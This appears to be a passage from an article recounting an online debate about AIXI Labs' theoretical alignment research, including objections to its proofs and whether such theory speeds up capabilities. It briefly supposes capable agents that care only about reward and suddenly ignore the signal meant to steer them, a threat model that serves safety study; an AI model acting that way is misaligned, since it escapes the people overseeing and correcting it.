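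These replies weaken the proposed alternatives more than they support the conjecture. Wyeth concedes much of the objection, writing that the usual framework does not address alignment because it assumes perfect alignment to the process that produces reward. Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI from rewards to more general goals, but someone still has to specify the goal.

The commenter proposed that theorists look for a series of agents that get better at assisting people until a more capable one suddenly ignores the signal, as AIXI does. If the early agents resembled today's systems, such a series would be much better evidence of danger than a proof about AIXI alone.

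### Could this research advance capabilities?

Another commenter asked what AIXI Labs would do if its work helped somebody build a powerful agent that cares only about reward. One reply was that the group studies variants of AIXI to apply their safety arguments to systems based on language models, and that approximating AIXI isn't part of its agenda. The commenter answered that any real system has to be an approximation because it must act in finite time. The group agreed, but said it wouldn't advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it.

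Capabilities research is hard to separate from alignment research here. Elsewhere in the same discussion, someone suggested combining an older approximation of AIXI with a language model to study its safety, and the lab replied that it already had a name for basically this idea. Ebtekar and colleagues also say that general-purpose AI systems can aim to approximate their bound on prediction loss, which is advice about capabilities.

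In a longer reply, the lab conceded that the fear has some basis. People who had thought a lot about AIXI or related theory arguably played key roles at the companies that scaled up AI, and a startup called Q Labs wants to build AIXI itself. But the lab argued that only useless alignment research is free of this risk. It added that engineers usually achieve a capability before theorists can explain it, so theory is more likely to help people understand dangerous systems than to create them. The launch announcement justifies publishing openly on the bleaker ground that advanced AI will probably arrive before the theory has had time to speed it up.
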